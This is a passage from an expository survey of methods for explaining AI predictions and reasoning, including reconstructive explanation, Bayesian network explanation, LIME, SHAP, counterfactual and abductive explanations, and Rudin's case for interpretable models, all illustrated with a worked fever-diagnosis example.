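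Their main argument, as Lacave and Díez summarise it, was that human experts do this too. When people explain how they solved a problem, they leave out some steps and sometimes add arguments that played no part in finding the solution but improve the explanation. The line of explanation can therefore differ from the line of reasoning.

Wick and Thompson built a prototype called REX, which explained the results of an expert system in four stages:

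1. The expert system produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter determines which clues to pass on.
3. An explanation module uses its own knowledge of the subject to find concepts that justify those clues.
4. Another module translates the result into English.

Suppose an expert system diagnosing the broken-down car checks the ignition, finds nothing wrong, and then uses the rule about spluttering to diagnose a clogged fuel filter. The filter in the second stage passes on only the spluttering and the diagnosis. The explanation module can draw on the facts that a clogged fuel filter restricts the flow of petrol and that an engine short of petrol splutters and dies, so it could produce this explanation: "The fuel filter was clogged, so too little petrol reached the engine, which spluttered and then died."

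The expert system reasoned from the spluttering to the filter, but the explanation goes from the filter to the spluttering. The explanation also adds the shortage of petrol, which the system never considered, and leaves out the ignition, which the system did consider. For a driver, the explanation is probably better than a trace. It is an evidence explanation with a clear mechanism, and the driver can check it by looking at the filter.

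### When a good story hides a mistake

A reconstructed explanation could persuade people to accept a conclusion that the system reached by bad reasoning. For example, the rule-based program for the fever case wrongly ranked infection A above infection B even after a positive test for B, because none of its rules let the test count against A.

Suppose a reconstructive system has to explain why A came first. Its explanation module has the information that A is ten times as common as B, that A often causes fever, and that the test for B sometimes gives a false positive. It could generate this explanation: "Infection A is common and would account for the fever. The positive test for B may be a false positive."

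Both sentences are true, and a physician might well accept them. But they imply that the program weighed the test result against how common A is, when the test had no effect on A. The rule trace would have been less persuasive but would have given the physician a chance to notice the mistake.

Southwick warned about explanations that make users happy with a conclusion without giving them the information they need to refute it. He thought a good measure of an explanation was whether it let someone act on the conclusion or reject it. By this measure, the explanation of infection A is worse than the trace, even though it is easier to read.

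Someone defending REX could cite Wick and Thompson's point that engineers can still use the trace to look for faults, while users get an explanation that makes sense to them. The defender could add that human experts also tidy up their explanations, and that REX at least starts from clues about the actual reasoning. A person who asks a language model to explain an earlier answer may have no assurance that the explanation starts from such clues.

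Reconstruction is normal among human experts, but that does not make it safe. The physicians who struggled to justify their own rules and the students who learned that bacteria eat glucose show that people can hold a good rule without knowing the real reason for it. People can presumably also find a plausible reason for a bad rule.

The clues are a better safeguard, but how much they help depends on the filter. If the filter kept the fact that the test had not changed the certainty of A, and the explanation included it, the physician could spot the problem. But someone might design a filter to remove this kind of detail. The more the filter removes, the more lines of reasoning the same explanation would fit.

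The reply works best when the explanation is a complete argument that the user can check. A mathematician may guess a theorem before finding a proof, and this does not weaken the proof. Similarly, a driver who opens the bonnet and finds a clogged filter does not need to know how the program reached that diagnosis. But the physician cannot check for infection A so easily, and true statements in favour of A are not a complete argument if they omit how strongly the test supports B. An explanation module designed to justify a given conclusion need not include the case against it unless its designers require this.

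We also can't rely on engineers to find all the mistakes. They can examine the trace of a case once they suspect something is wrong with it, but they will often depend on users to tell them. A physician who finds the explanation of infection A convincing has no reason to report the case.

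## Explaining how evidence moved a probability

A program that uses a Bayesian network can also record its steps, but few physicians would learn much from the record. In the fever case, the program might average over whether the patient has infection A to get a fever probability of 0.906 with infection B and 0.06 without it. It would then multiply each number by the matching probabilities for B and for the test, and divide the result for B by the total to get 0.733. Another program might compute the probability of every combination of infections and add up the probabilities of those that include B. A third might simulate a million patients, keep those with a fever and a positive test, and count how many have B.

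MYCIN's steps were readable because experts had written the rules in medical terms. No expert wrote the 0.906, which combines how common infection A is with how often each infection causes fever. In a network with dozens of variables, the record could contain thousands of such numbers. Suermondt and Cooper noted that developers of rule-based systems had often claimed that probabilistic reasoning was difficult or impossible to explain.

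In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, a 1990 paper with a later online date, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) asked whether developers had to choose between "the unreliable and the inexplicable". They pointed out that there was surprisingly little evidence that certainty factors describe human reasoning better than probabilities do. Like most researchers who worked on the problem, they left the arithmetic unchanged and explained how the evidence affects the result.

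### Adding up the weight of evidence

The simplest method uses the statistician I. J. Good's *weight of evidence*, which measures how strongly a finding e favours a hypothesis H:

W(H : e) = log [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)]

The fraction is a likelihood ratio. If we also write the probability of H as log odds, log [P(H) / P(not H)], then Bayes' theorem becomes addition: the log odds after a finding are the log odds before it plus its weight. With logarithms to base 10, the fever case looks like this:

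| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight for B | Log odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | −2.00 | 0.010 |
| Fever | 15.1 | +1.18 | −0.82 | 0.132 |
| Positive test | 18 | +1.26 | +0.44 | 0.733 |

The fever and the test result are almost equally strong evidence for B, and their weights are the same in either order. However, the amount each one raises the probability of B depends on which comes first. When the fever comes first, the test seems far more important because it raises the probability by 60 percentage points rather than 12, but if the test result comes first, the fever accounts for most of the rise.

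The order matters for infection A, but it doesn't matter for B because, once we know whether the patient has B, the fever doesn't change the probability of the test result.

| Order | Weight of fever for A | Weight of test for A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | +1.83 | −1.15 | +0.68 |
| Test first | +0.68 | 0 | +0.68 |

Because of explaining away, a positive test counts against A only once the fever is known. If A is absent, B must have caused the fever, so the test has a 90% chance of being positive. If A is present, the chance is about 6%. The fever and the test together change A's probability by the same amount in either order, but how much of that change is due to the test depends on which is considered first, and both answers are correct.

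Lacave and Díez describe two systems that displayed these weights. PATHFINDER drew a bar for each possible value of a finding to show how far that value favoured one disease over another. A later method by David Madigan and colleagues listed all the findings in an "evidence balance sheet". Lacave and Díez warn that the sheet's figures depend on the order in which the user enters the findings.

### Leaving out a finding

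INSITE, a program Suermondt developed in the early 1990s, avoids the problem of order by comparing the final result with what it would have been without a given finding. It explains why the evidence affects a variable in the way the system reports. Suermondt and Cooper expected users to want this explanation when a result surprised them. A result might surprise users because there were too many findings to weigh unaided, because some findings conflicted, or because they disagreed with the people who built the network.

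The cost of omitting a finding f is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

cost(f) = Σ P(d | E) × log [P(d | E) / P(d | E without f)]

Here E is all the evidence, and the sum is over the possible values d of the variable in question. Without the test, the probability of B would be 0.132, so with natural logarithms the cost of omitting the test is

0.733 × ln (0.733 / 0.132) + 0.267 × ln (0.267 / 0.868) = 0.94

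The cost of omitting the fever is 0.84 nats. These costs rank the findings but, unlike weights, they do not add up. The cost of omitting both findings is 2.80 nats, much more than the sum of the separate costs, 0.94 + 0.84 = 1.78.

INSITE also checks whether each finding agrees with the overall result. The evidence as a whole raises the probability of infection A from 0.10 to 0.345. Without the test, the probability would be 0.882, so the test lowers it and conflicts with the overall change.

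The program then looks for the chains of variables through which a finding acts. In the chest network mentioned earlier, one chain runs from an abnormal X-ray through lung cancer and smoking to bronchitis. INSITE compares each variable's probability before and after the evidence, and drops the chain if any of these probabilities hardly changes, because little influence can have passed through that variable. It also tests the effect of removing individual arrows from the network, and uses the results to highlight chains that support the conclusion and shade those that conflict with it.

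*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) points out that leaving out one finding at a time can miss important evidence. In the version of the two-arsonist example where either match is enough, a program that knows about both matches would predict a fire. Omitting either match alone doesn't change the prediction, so neither seems to matter. INSITE can omit findings in groups, which would solve this, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of findings.

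### Following the signs

Henrion and Druzdzel's first method follows only the direction of each effect and ignores the numbers. An arrow from X to Y is positive if X makes Y more likely, or at least no less likely, whatever the state of Y's other causes. All the arrows in the fever case are positive.

A program can follow an arrow forwards, from cause to effect, or backwards, from effect to cause, and the sign stays the same. But it needs a separate rule for going from one cause to another through a shared effect. Before anyone observes the effect, two independent causes have no bearing on each other. Afterwards, one may explain away the other. Henrion and Druzdzel wrote that nobody seemed to have worked out exactly when this happens, and proved that, for independent causes A and B of an observed effect C, A makes B less likely when

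P(C | both) × P(C | neither) < P(C | A only) × P(C | B only)

In the fever case, the left side is 0.96 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the infections explain each other away. If the left side is larger, the effect is reversed. Fire needs both fuel and a spark. If the chance of smoke is 90% when both are present and 10% otherwise, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.01. Someone who sees smoke and then finds fuel should become more confident that there was a spark.

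To explain a longer inference, the program multiplies the signs along the path. Henrion and Druzdzel's example is a man called Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. He notices small paw prints, which suggest a cat, and then hears a dog barking in the next room. Their method explains how the barking affects the probability of a cold:

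1. The barking is evidence for a dog (+).
2. The dog helps to explain the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely (−).
3. Without a cat, an allergy is less likely (+, because the two fall together).
4. With an allergy less likely, a cold is needed more to explain the sneezing (−).

Two negative signs make a positive, so the barking makes a cold more likely. In Henrion and Druzdzel's figures, the probability of a cold is 0.52 after the sneezing. The paw prints lower it to about 0.27, and the barking raises it back to about 0.44. Most of the people they recorded thinking aloud about this problem got the directions of these changes right without using numbers.

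For infection A, the same method shows that the positive test makes B more likely and that B explains away A. But signs alone cannot show whether A is now more or less likely than at the start, since the fever raises its probability and the test lowers it. Lacave and Díez note that combining positive and negative influences very often gives the answer "unknown". Later researchers distinguished strong influences from weak ones to resolve some of these cases.

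### The same explanation for different programs

Lacave and Díez find it interesting that INSITE does not depend on the algorithm that computes the probabilities. It would give the same costs and chains whether the program added up combinations of infections or passed messages between neighbouring nodes, so its explanations can't describe the steps the program took. They provide output attribution and show which parts of the network connect the evidence to the result.

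Weights of evidence are a less clear case. When a program uses Pearl's message passing, the node for fever sends the node for B the numbers 0.906 and 0.06. Their ratio is 15.1, so the fever's weight of 1.18 corresponds to something the program computed. A program that only adds up combinations of infections never computes that ratio. The fever's line in a balance sheet therefore comes close to explaining the process of the first program, but not of the second.

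For a physician, it is usually enough to understand how the answer depends on the evidence. A Bayesian network determines the correct probability, so every exact algorithm must give 0.733, whatever steps it takes. MYCIN's rules were both its knowledge and its procedure, so a physician had to see which ones it had used. With a Bayesian network, the steps become important when a program gets a different answer. If a simulation gives 0.60 because too few of its imaginary patients had both findings, INSITE can only show how that 0.60 changes when someone removes a finding. A developer would need to examine the run to find out what went wrong.

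Ignoring the steps can also be an advantage. In the rule-based version of the fever case, a physician who removed the test and saw infection A stay at 0.8 would know, without reading the trace, that the test had no effect on A. The physician would not know which rule was missing.

### Explaining a probability with stories

Henrion and Druzdzel found that people thinking aloud about Harry more often told stories than followed signs. In one story, Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and the dog explains the paw prints. Their program QIQ explains probabilities by comparing such scenarios. If a user asks why a cold has a probability of 0.52 after the sneezing, QIQ gives these figures, which it has rounded:

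| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cold, and no cat, so no allergy | 0.47 |
| Other scenarios with a cold | 0.06 |
| No cold, and a cat causing an allergy | 0.48 |

It adds that the first and third are about equally likely because colds and cats are both unlikely.

Each scenario is an evidence explanation, a story about what made Harry sneeze. Comparing the scenarios explains why the probability of a cold is 0.52. The two explanations can support different conclusions. The most probable single scenario contains no cold, but a cold is still slightly more likely than not because the probabilities of the other scenarios that include one add up.

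For the fever case, QIQ's method would list "B without A" at 0.655 and "both" at 0.078, against "A without B" at 0.267. This list would be a process explanation if the program had computed the answer by adding up the combinations. Henrion and Druzdzel observe that comparing scenarios is exact if all of them are included. But a program that finds the probability of B by passing messages never computes the 0.655. Lacave and Díez classify scenarios as a way of explaining reasoning, although they acknowledge that the algorithm does not use them.

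The explanation is still true of the network, and the probability of B follows from it. The reconstructed explanation of infection A left out how strongly the test supported B. This explanation is also safer than that one, because QIQ has to list the main scenarios that count against the conclusion, with their probabilities.

QIQ keeps its explanations short by grouping the less probable scenarios together. Henrion and Druzdzel recognised that this could be a mistake in medicine, where an unlikely scenario that ends in death may deserve more attention than a likely one with milder consequences. They suggested selecting scenarios by their consequences as well as their probability.

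### Putting the network's reasoning into words

Most programs that explain Bayesian networks in words fill in templates, according to *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language* (Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter, 2020). Their designers have to decide what to include and which words should stand for which numbers.

The second decision is harder than it looks. Henrion and Druzdzel mention that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean quite different things by "uncommon", so QIQ lets users choose their own phrases and see the numbers beside them. Changes in probability are even harder to put into words. Lacave and Díez describe an early scheme that used "a great deal more likely" whenever a probability rose at least fivefold. By that rule, the fever and the test both made infection B a great deal more likely. In a later experiment, people's choice of words followed the difference between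 two probabilities more closely than the ratio. Wording based on differences would sound more natural, but it would make the fever seem unimportant just because it came first.

Kyrimi and colleagues designed their explanations for emergency departments, using a network that predicts whether an injured patient's blood will fail to clot. They adapted INSITE's method so that it needs no user input and can handle continuous measurements. The first level of the explanation lists the important findings for and against the prediction. In one case, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury support an increased risk, while the absence of a long bone fracture counts against it. The second level shows how the evidence changed two intermediate variables, the severity of tissue injury and the supply of oxygen to the tissues. The third shows which findings affected each variable.

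They tested the explanations with 16 clinicians and 10 cases. In 71% of responses, the explanation included at least half of the factors that the clinician had considered important. The clinicians rated 65% of the explanations as clear, although they found the third level too complicated. But the explanations did not increase their trust in the predictions (p = 0.82) or change what they planned to do next. This may be due more to the test than to the explanations, because the researchers had selected cases that the model got right and the clinicians were very experienced, so there was little for an explanation to correct. The overlap with the clinicians' own reasons is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it has no bearing on whether they are faithful.

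*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* comes closer to describing a process. Its explanations follow the paths that messages take in the loopy message passing algorithm, and describe the change in log odds at each step with words such as "weakly" or "strongly". It presents two paths together if their joint effect differs substantially from the product of their separate effects. To describe explaining away, it can first give the usual conclusion and then the reason to depart from it. Adapted to the fever case, this might read: "Usually, if the patient has a fever, they have infection A. Since infection B is probably present, we infer that A is absent instead."

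But the steps in these explanations only imitate the algorithm's. Probabilities recalculated from them in seven networks were off by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, though their ranking was nearly the same (the correlation was at least 0.92). The explanations also tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. A user can therefore see roughly where the influence went, but the stated effects do not quite add up to the algorithm's answer.

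The researchers compared the new method with an older one by Kyrimi and colleagues and with a plain statement of how the probability changed. They recruited 25 volunteers from their professional network and excluded four who had misunderstood the task or rushed it. The remaining participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand, on a five-point scale. The new method scored 4.1, the plain statement 3.24 and the older method 3.15. Some participants could not see why the older method ignored certain findings.

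Few published studies had tested explanations of Bayesian networks on people. Babakov (2025) knew of only these two, but there were others, including Suermondt and Cooper's small trial of INSITE and *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), a survey in which people interpreted the output of four methods. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín) added a study of 124 people from varied backgrounds, in which explanations significantly improved understanding and trust. But participants often considered a prediction justified even without an explanation, so their approval is weak evidence that they had followed the reasoning.

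*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have trouble understanding these networks despite their reputation for transparency. Developers have also begun to use language models to word explanations. *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts* (Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant built for a causal model of French breadmaking, and reports some unique advantages but also many challenges. Such an assistant can answer questions that no template anticipated. But unlike a template, which can only report effects that the explanation program has calculated, a language model could describe a chain of influence that isn't in the network, so someone would have to check its answers.

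## Explaining a prediction without its process

A physician who looks inside a Bayesian network can at least recognise its variables, because they are named after infections and symptoms. The numbers inside a neural network come from training, and nobody gives most of them a meaning. A complete record of how the network reached one prediction would be faithful, but it could contain millions of multiplications and no medical terms.

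Researchers in machine learning mostly responded by explaining which inputs a prediction depends on, without explaining the steps that produced it. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes part of this change. People traditionally considered a model interpretable if they could summarise its behaviour as a whole. The newer methods summarise its behaviour for a single prediction, which may be possible even when the whole model is too complicated to summarise. They provide output attribution, as INSITE had for Bayesian networks in the early 1990s.

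Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined "explaining a prediction" as presenting text or images that help people understand how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and a headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They expected a doctor to compare this list with their medical knowledge before deciding whether to trust the prediction. But the doctor could not work out from the list how the model had combined the three symptoms.

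### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues produced such lists with a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME treats the model as a black box, so it works on any model that someone can run. It has five steps:

1. Describe the case in terms people understand, such as which words a document contains.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing some of these parts at random.
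3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Fit a simple formula to the results, so that copies more like the original count for more.
5. Report the parts with the largest weights in the formula.

The formula g that LIME looks for minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and π measures how close each copy is to the case. L measures how badly g matches f near the case, and Ω measures how complicated g is.

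We can try this on the Bayesian network from the fever case. There are two findings, so there are only four possible copies.

| Findings kept | Probability of infection B |
|---|---|
| Fever and positive test | 0.733 |
| Fever only | 0.132 |
| Positive test only | 0.154 |
| Neither | 0.010 |

If a copy counts half as much for each finding removed, the best formula is

probability of B ≈ −0.19 + 0.43 (if the fever is kept) + 0.45 (if the test is kept)

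This correctly shows that the two findings matter about equally. But the formula gives the patient a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.73, and with neither finding it gives −0.19, which cannot be a probability. Together, the two findings raise the probability by much more than the sum of their separate effects, and a formula that only adds weights cannot represent that. The weights also depend on how much each of the four copies counts, a choice that has nothing to do with the network. If all four count equally, the weights fall to 0.35 and 0.37.

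LIME can still reveal serious faults in a classifier without anyone needing to know its steps. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of new messages right. When they used LIME on one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned from the message headers, so it would probably fail on text from other sources.

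Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, no list of image regions can explain why, because the colour is everywhere. A model's behaviour may also be too complicated near the case for any simple formula to fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process itself introduces uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

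### Averaging over every order

As the fever case showed, how much a finding raises a probability can depend on which finding comes first. *Shapley values* deal with this by averaging over every possible order. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among players who had cooperated. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to predictions in a method called SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players. The value of input i is

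φᵢ = (1 / M!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum is over all M! orders. S is the set of inputs that come before i in an order, and v is the model's expected output when only those inputs are known. The fever case has two orders.

| Order | Rise from the fever | Rise from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 0.122 | 0.601 |
| Test first | 0.579 | 0.144 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.351 | 0.372 |

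The two averages add up to 0.723, which is the whole rise from 0.010 to 0.733. Lundberg and Lee called this property *local accuracy*. They proved that, among methods that add up one number per input, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties. *Missingness* means that an absent input gets zero. *Consistency* means that an input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. But Lundberg and Lee found a way to weight the altered copies so that a LIME-style fit produces exactly the Shapley values.

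An average over orders does not describe a step that any program took. It can also hide how the inputs interact. For infection A, the fever gets +0.51 and the test gets −0.27. A physician could easily wrongly conclude that a positive test is evidence against A even in a patient without a fever.

Bayesian networks can give a probability when a finding is missing, but most models need a value for every input. Lundberg and Lee therefore defined v as the model's average output over cases that match the known inputs. This average can be hard to compute, so they allowed an approximation that treats the inputs as independent and fills in the missing ones with values drawn from the whole population. The approximation can give a different answer from the exact definition.

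### A model that ignores fever

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient's test for infection B is positive and 0 if it is negative. The model also takes fever as an input but doesn't use it. The patient has a fever and a positive test, so the output is 1.

Before we know either finding, the expected output is 0.0585, the proportion of all patients who test positive. Among patients with a fever, the proportion is 0.1625, because B causes both fever and positive tests. Learning about the fever first therefore raises the expected output by 0.104, while learning about it second adds nothing, because the test has already determined the output. The fever's average contribution is 0.052, and the test accounts for the remaining 0.890.

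If we instead fill in the missing test result from the whole population, the expected output is 0.0585 with or without the fever.

| Version | Fever | Positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Respects correlations (*observational*) | 0.052 | 0.890 |
| Breaks correlations (*interventional*) | 0 | 0.942 |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that neither version is right in general. Interventional values are true to the model because they give zero to any input the model never uses, but computing them requires running the model on combinations that may be impossible, such as a very heavy person with a tiny waist. Observational values are true to the data because they reflect which inputs go together in real cases, but they can give credit to inputs the model never uses.

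Chen and colleagues found the first effect in real data. Using a survey of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years, with age, income, blood pressure and waist size as inputs. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was sizeable because it is correlated with inputs such as waist size. This can be useful if, for instance, a lender has removed ethnicity from a model, because observational values may reveal that the model still depends on it indirectly.

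Two further experiments compared the versions by use. In the first, a model predicted whether people would default on loans. The researchers reset each applicant's inputs to the average one at a time, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the interventional values. However, this result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's interventional value is

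φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the input's coefficient, xᵢ is the applicant's value and μᵢ is the average. This is exactly how much the model's score changes when someone resets the input to the average.

The second experiment, on discovering causes, used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, and it sometimes picked the wrong one. Ranking genes by observational values found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because observational values spread credit across each group. But interventional values did about as well when the researchers trained a different kind of model that spreads the credit itself. That took seconds, whereas preparing the observational values took six hours.

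The 0.052 for fever is therefore correct but easy to misread. A nurse who knew only that the patient had a fever could use it to predict the model's output slightly better. It would be wrong to conclude that the model used the fever, or that the fever helped cause the positive test. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version based on causes in the world. For linear models whose two inputs share a common cause, this version gives the same values as the interventional one. In our example it would also give fever zero, since making a patient feverish does not change their test result.

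Chen and colleagues thought that being true to the model was best for most explanations of AI systems. That seems right for anyone who wants to know what the model did, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A person who is refused a loan may care more about what would have changed the decision than about how much each input contributed to it. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced the opposite result. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of an applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017)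 discusses such explanations as a way to help people understand decisions, contest them, and get a different result in future.

Several small changes may each be enough to alter a prediction. Suppose a program recommends treatment for infection B whenever its probability is above one half. For the patient with a fever and a positive test, it would not have recommended treatment if the test had been negative (probability 0.016) or if the patient had had no fever (0.018). Each is a single change, and there is no obvious reason for the program to report one rather than the other. Rudin pointed out that the smallest change can also differ from person to person. One applicant may find it easy to pay off $1,000, while another might find it easier to get a better-paid job.

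A counterfactual can describe what would change a model's output and still be poor advice. If the patient took paracetamol and the fever went away, the program might withdraw its recommendation, but the patient would still have the infection.

### Inputs that guarantee the answer

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, took an approach based on logic. An *abductive explanation* of a prediction is a set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are, and from which nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee. If E is the set, f is the model and c is its prediction, then

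for every input x that agrees with E, f(x) = c

and no smaller part of E has this property. For the model that ignores fever, the only abductive explanation is the positive test. For the program that recommends treatment above one half, it is the fever and the positive test together, because changing either could reverse the recommendation.

The name comes from a formal similarity to abduction about the world, such as diagnosis by set covering. The model corresponds to the medical knowledge, the prediction to the symptoms, and the input values to the diseases.

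But the two kinds of abduction serve different purposes. A physician who infers infection B from a fever may be wrong, whereas the values in an abductive explanation are already known and guarantee the prediction. With a diagnostic model, the direction is also reversed. Abduction about the world goes from the fever and the test result to the infection that caused them, while an abductive explanation goes from the diagnosis back to the fever and the test result. The abductive explanation is therefore an output attribution that makes a precise claim.

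### Paths with unnecessary tests

Decision trees show how this kind of attribution differs from a trace. A decision tree checks one input at a time, and each result determines what it checks next. Suppose a tree first checks whether a patient has a cough (x₁). Whatever the result, it then checks whether a test is positive (x₂) and, if so, diagnoses an infection.

For a patient with a cough and a positive test, the path through the tree is "cough, positive test, infection". This trace is faithful because the program did check for a cough, but the cough made no difference to the diagnosis. The correct output attribution is {x₂}, the positive test, and it would be the same for a program that never checked for a cough. If x₁ were an expensive scan, only the trace would show that patients were having the scan unnecessarily.

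A developer could delete the first check from this tree, but in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed that the problem also occurs in trees that nobody can simplify. For example, a tree that answers yes if x₁ or x₂ is true has to check one of them first. If it starts with x₁, and x₁ is false but x₂ is true, the path contains both results, although x₂ alone guarantees the answer. A larger tree answers yes if x₁ and x₂ are both true, or if x₃ and x₄ are both true. When only x₂ is false, the tree checks all four inputs, although x₃ and x₄ are enough. With more pairs of inputs, the path can be arbitrarily long while the abductive explanation still has only two inputs.

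Izza and colleagues tested decision trees from two learning programs on a range of public datasets. On average, 32% of the paths in one program's trees and 47% in the other's contained at least one unnecessary check. They concluded that decision trees can hardly be called interpretable in some settings. That conclusion depends on their measure of interpretability, which is how concisely a model explains its predictions. A path with an unnecessary check is a poor explanation of what the prediction depended on, but it still correctly describes how the tree reached it.

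Sometimes the attribution includes inputs that the program never checked. One of their trees checks x₁, then decides using x₃ if x₁ is true, or x₂ and x₄ if it is false. When all four are true, the program checks only x₁ and x₃. But x₂, x₃ and x₄ together also guarantee the answer, so they form a second abductive explanation. A user can avoid this by restricting the explanation to inputs on the path the program took. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) develops several ways to compute these "abductive path explanations".

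### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin objected to the whole practice of explaining a black box after the fact when the stakes are high, as in medicine and criminal justice. She was mainly concerned with explanations that consist of a second, simpler model meant to imitate the first. Her central argument goes like this:

1. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, we could use it instead and would not need the black box.
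2. So if we still need the black box, its explanation must sometimes be wrong.
3. We usually cannot tell whether it is wrong in a particular case, so we cannot trust it, or the black box.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, we can build an interpretable model that is just as accurate.
5. So we should use the interpretable model.

A second model that makes the same predictions may use different inputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Because race is correlated with both inputs in the data, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well by predicting arrest for people who are black. She thought that journalists at ProPublica had mistakenly used a second model to infer what COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, depended on. They fitted a linear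 model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after taking age and criminal history into account. Rudin argued that their model could not show that COMPAS used race, though she did not claim to know that it ignored race.

Rudin suggested calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Her proposed wording is close to the distinction between output attribution and process explanation, and it would prevent some misunderstandings.

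She also argued that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. In her example, a saliency map for a picture of a husky highlights almost the same regions whether it is explaining why the picture might show a husky or a flute. The map shows where the relevant information is in the picture, but not how the network uses it.

The fourth step needs evidence, because many people assume that the most accurate models have to be complicated. Rudin reported that a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items. Using more items also creates more chances for error. If clerks enter 1% of items wrongly, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake.

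Rudin gave a general reason to expect similar results elsewhere. Data are limited, so many different models often fit them almost equally well. She called these models the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model that people can understand. This argument is plausible, but it describes what usually happens and does not guarantee that anyone can find such a model.

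### Replies to Rudin

The first two steps of Rudin's argument apply only to explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. More limited claims can be exactly true. "Without the test, the answer would have been 13%" is exactly true of the fever network, although that sentence could not replace the network. Abductive explanations are also exact. The argument is a stronger objection to LIME, because LIME's formula gave our patient the wrong probability. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that a complete match is often impossible, so they aimed only to match the model near the case being explained, and suggested showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits there.

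An incomplete explanation can also expose a bad model, as the words "Posting" and "Host" did. Rudin partly conceded this when she described a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which identified the type of X-ray machine. She wrote that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem.

The main disagreement is about accuracy. Lundberg and Lee started from the view that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets, though they agreed that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Rudin's evidence that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. For images, she cited networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular bird, and were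 about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. She allowed that some high-stakes decisions might need a black box, but she had not come across such a case.

Rudin proposed that nobody deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal with the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make such decisions. Her weaker proposal, to require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable models for the same task, seems easier to defend because it would produce evidence on the main point of disagreement, whichever side is right.

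Interpretable models would not remove the need for attribution, however. A patient reading a path through a decision tree, a standard example of an interpretable model, might still need help to find out which checks mattered.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

People often use Shapley values to predict what a model would do if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this can be no better than guessing. It gave the example of a study in which researchers analysed cancer trials and inferred that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment.

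The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the numbers it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some baseline group of cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the number it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline case to the actual one.

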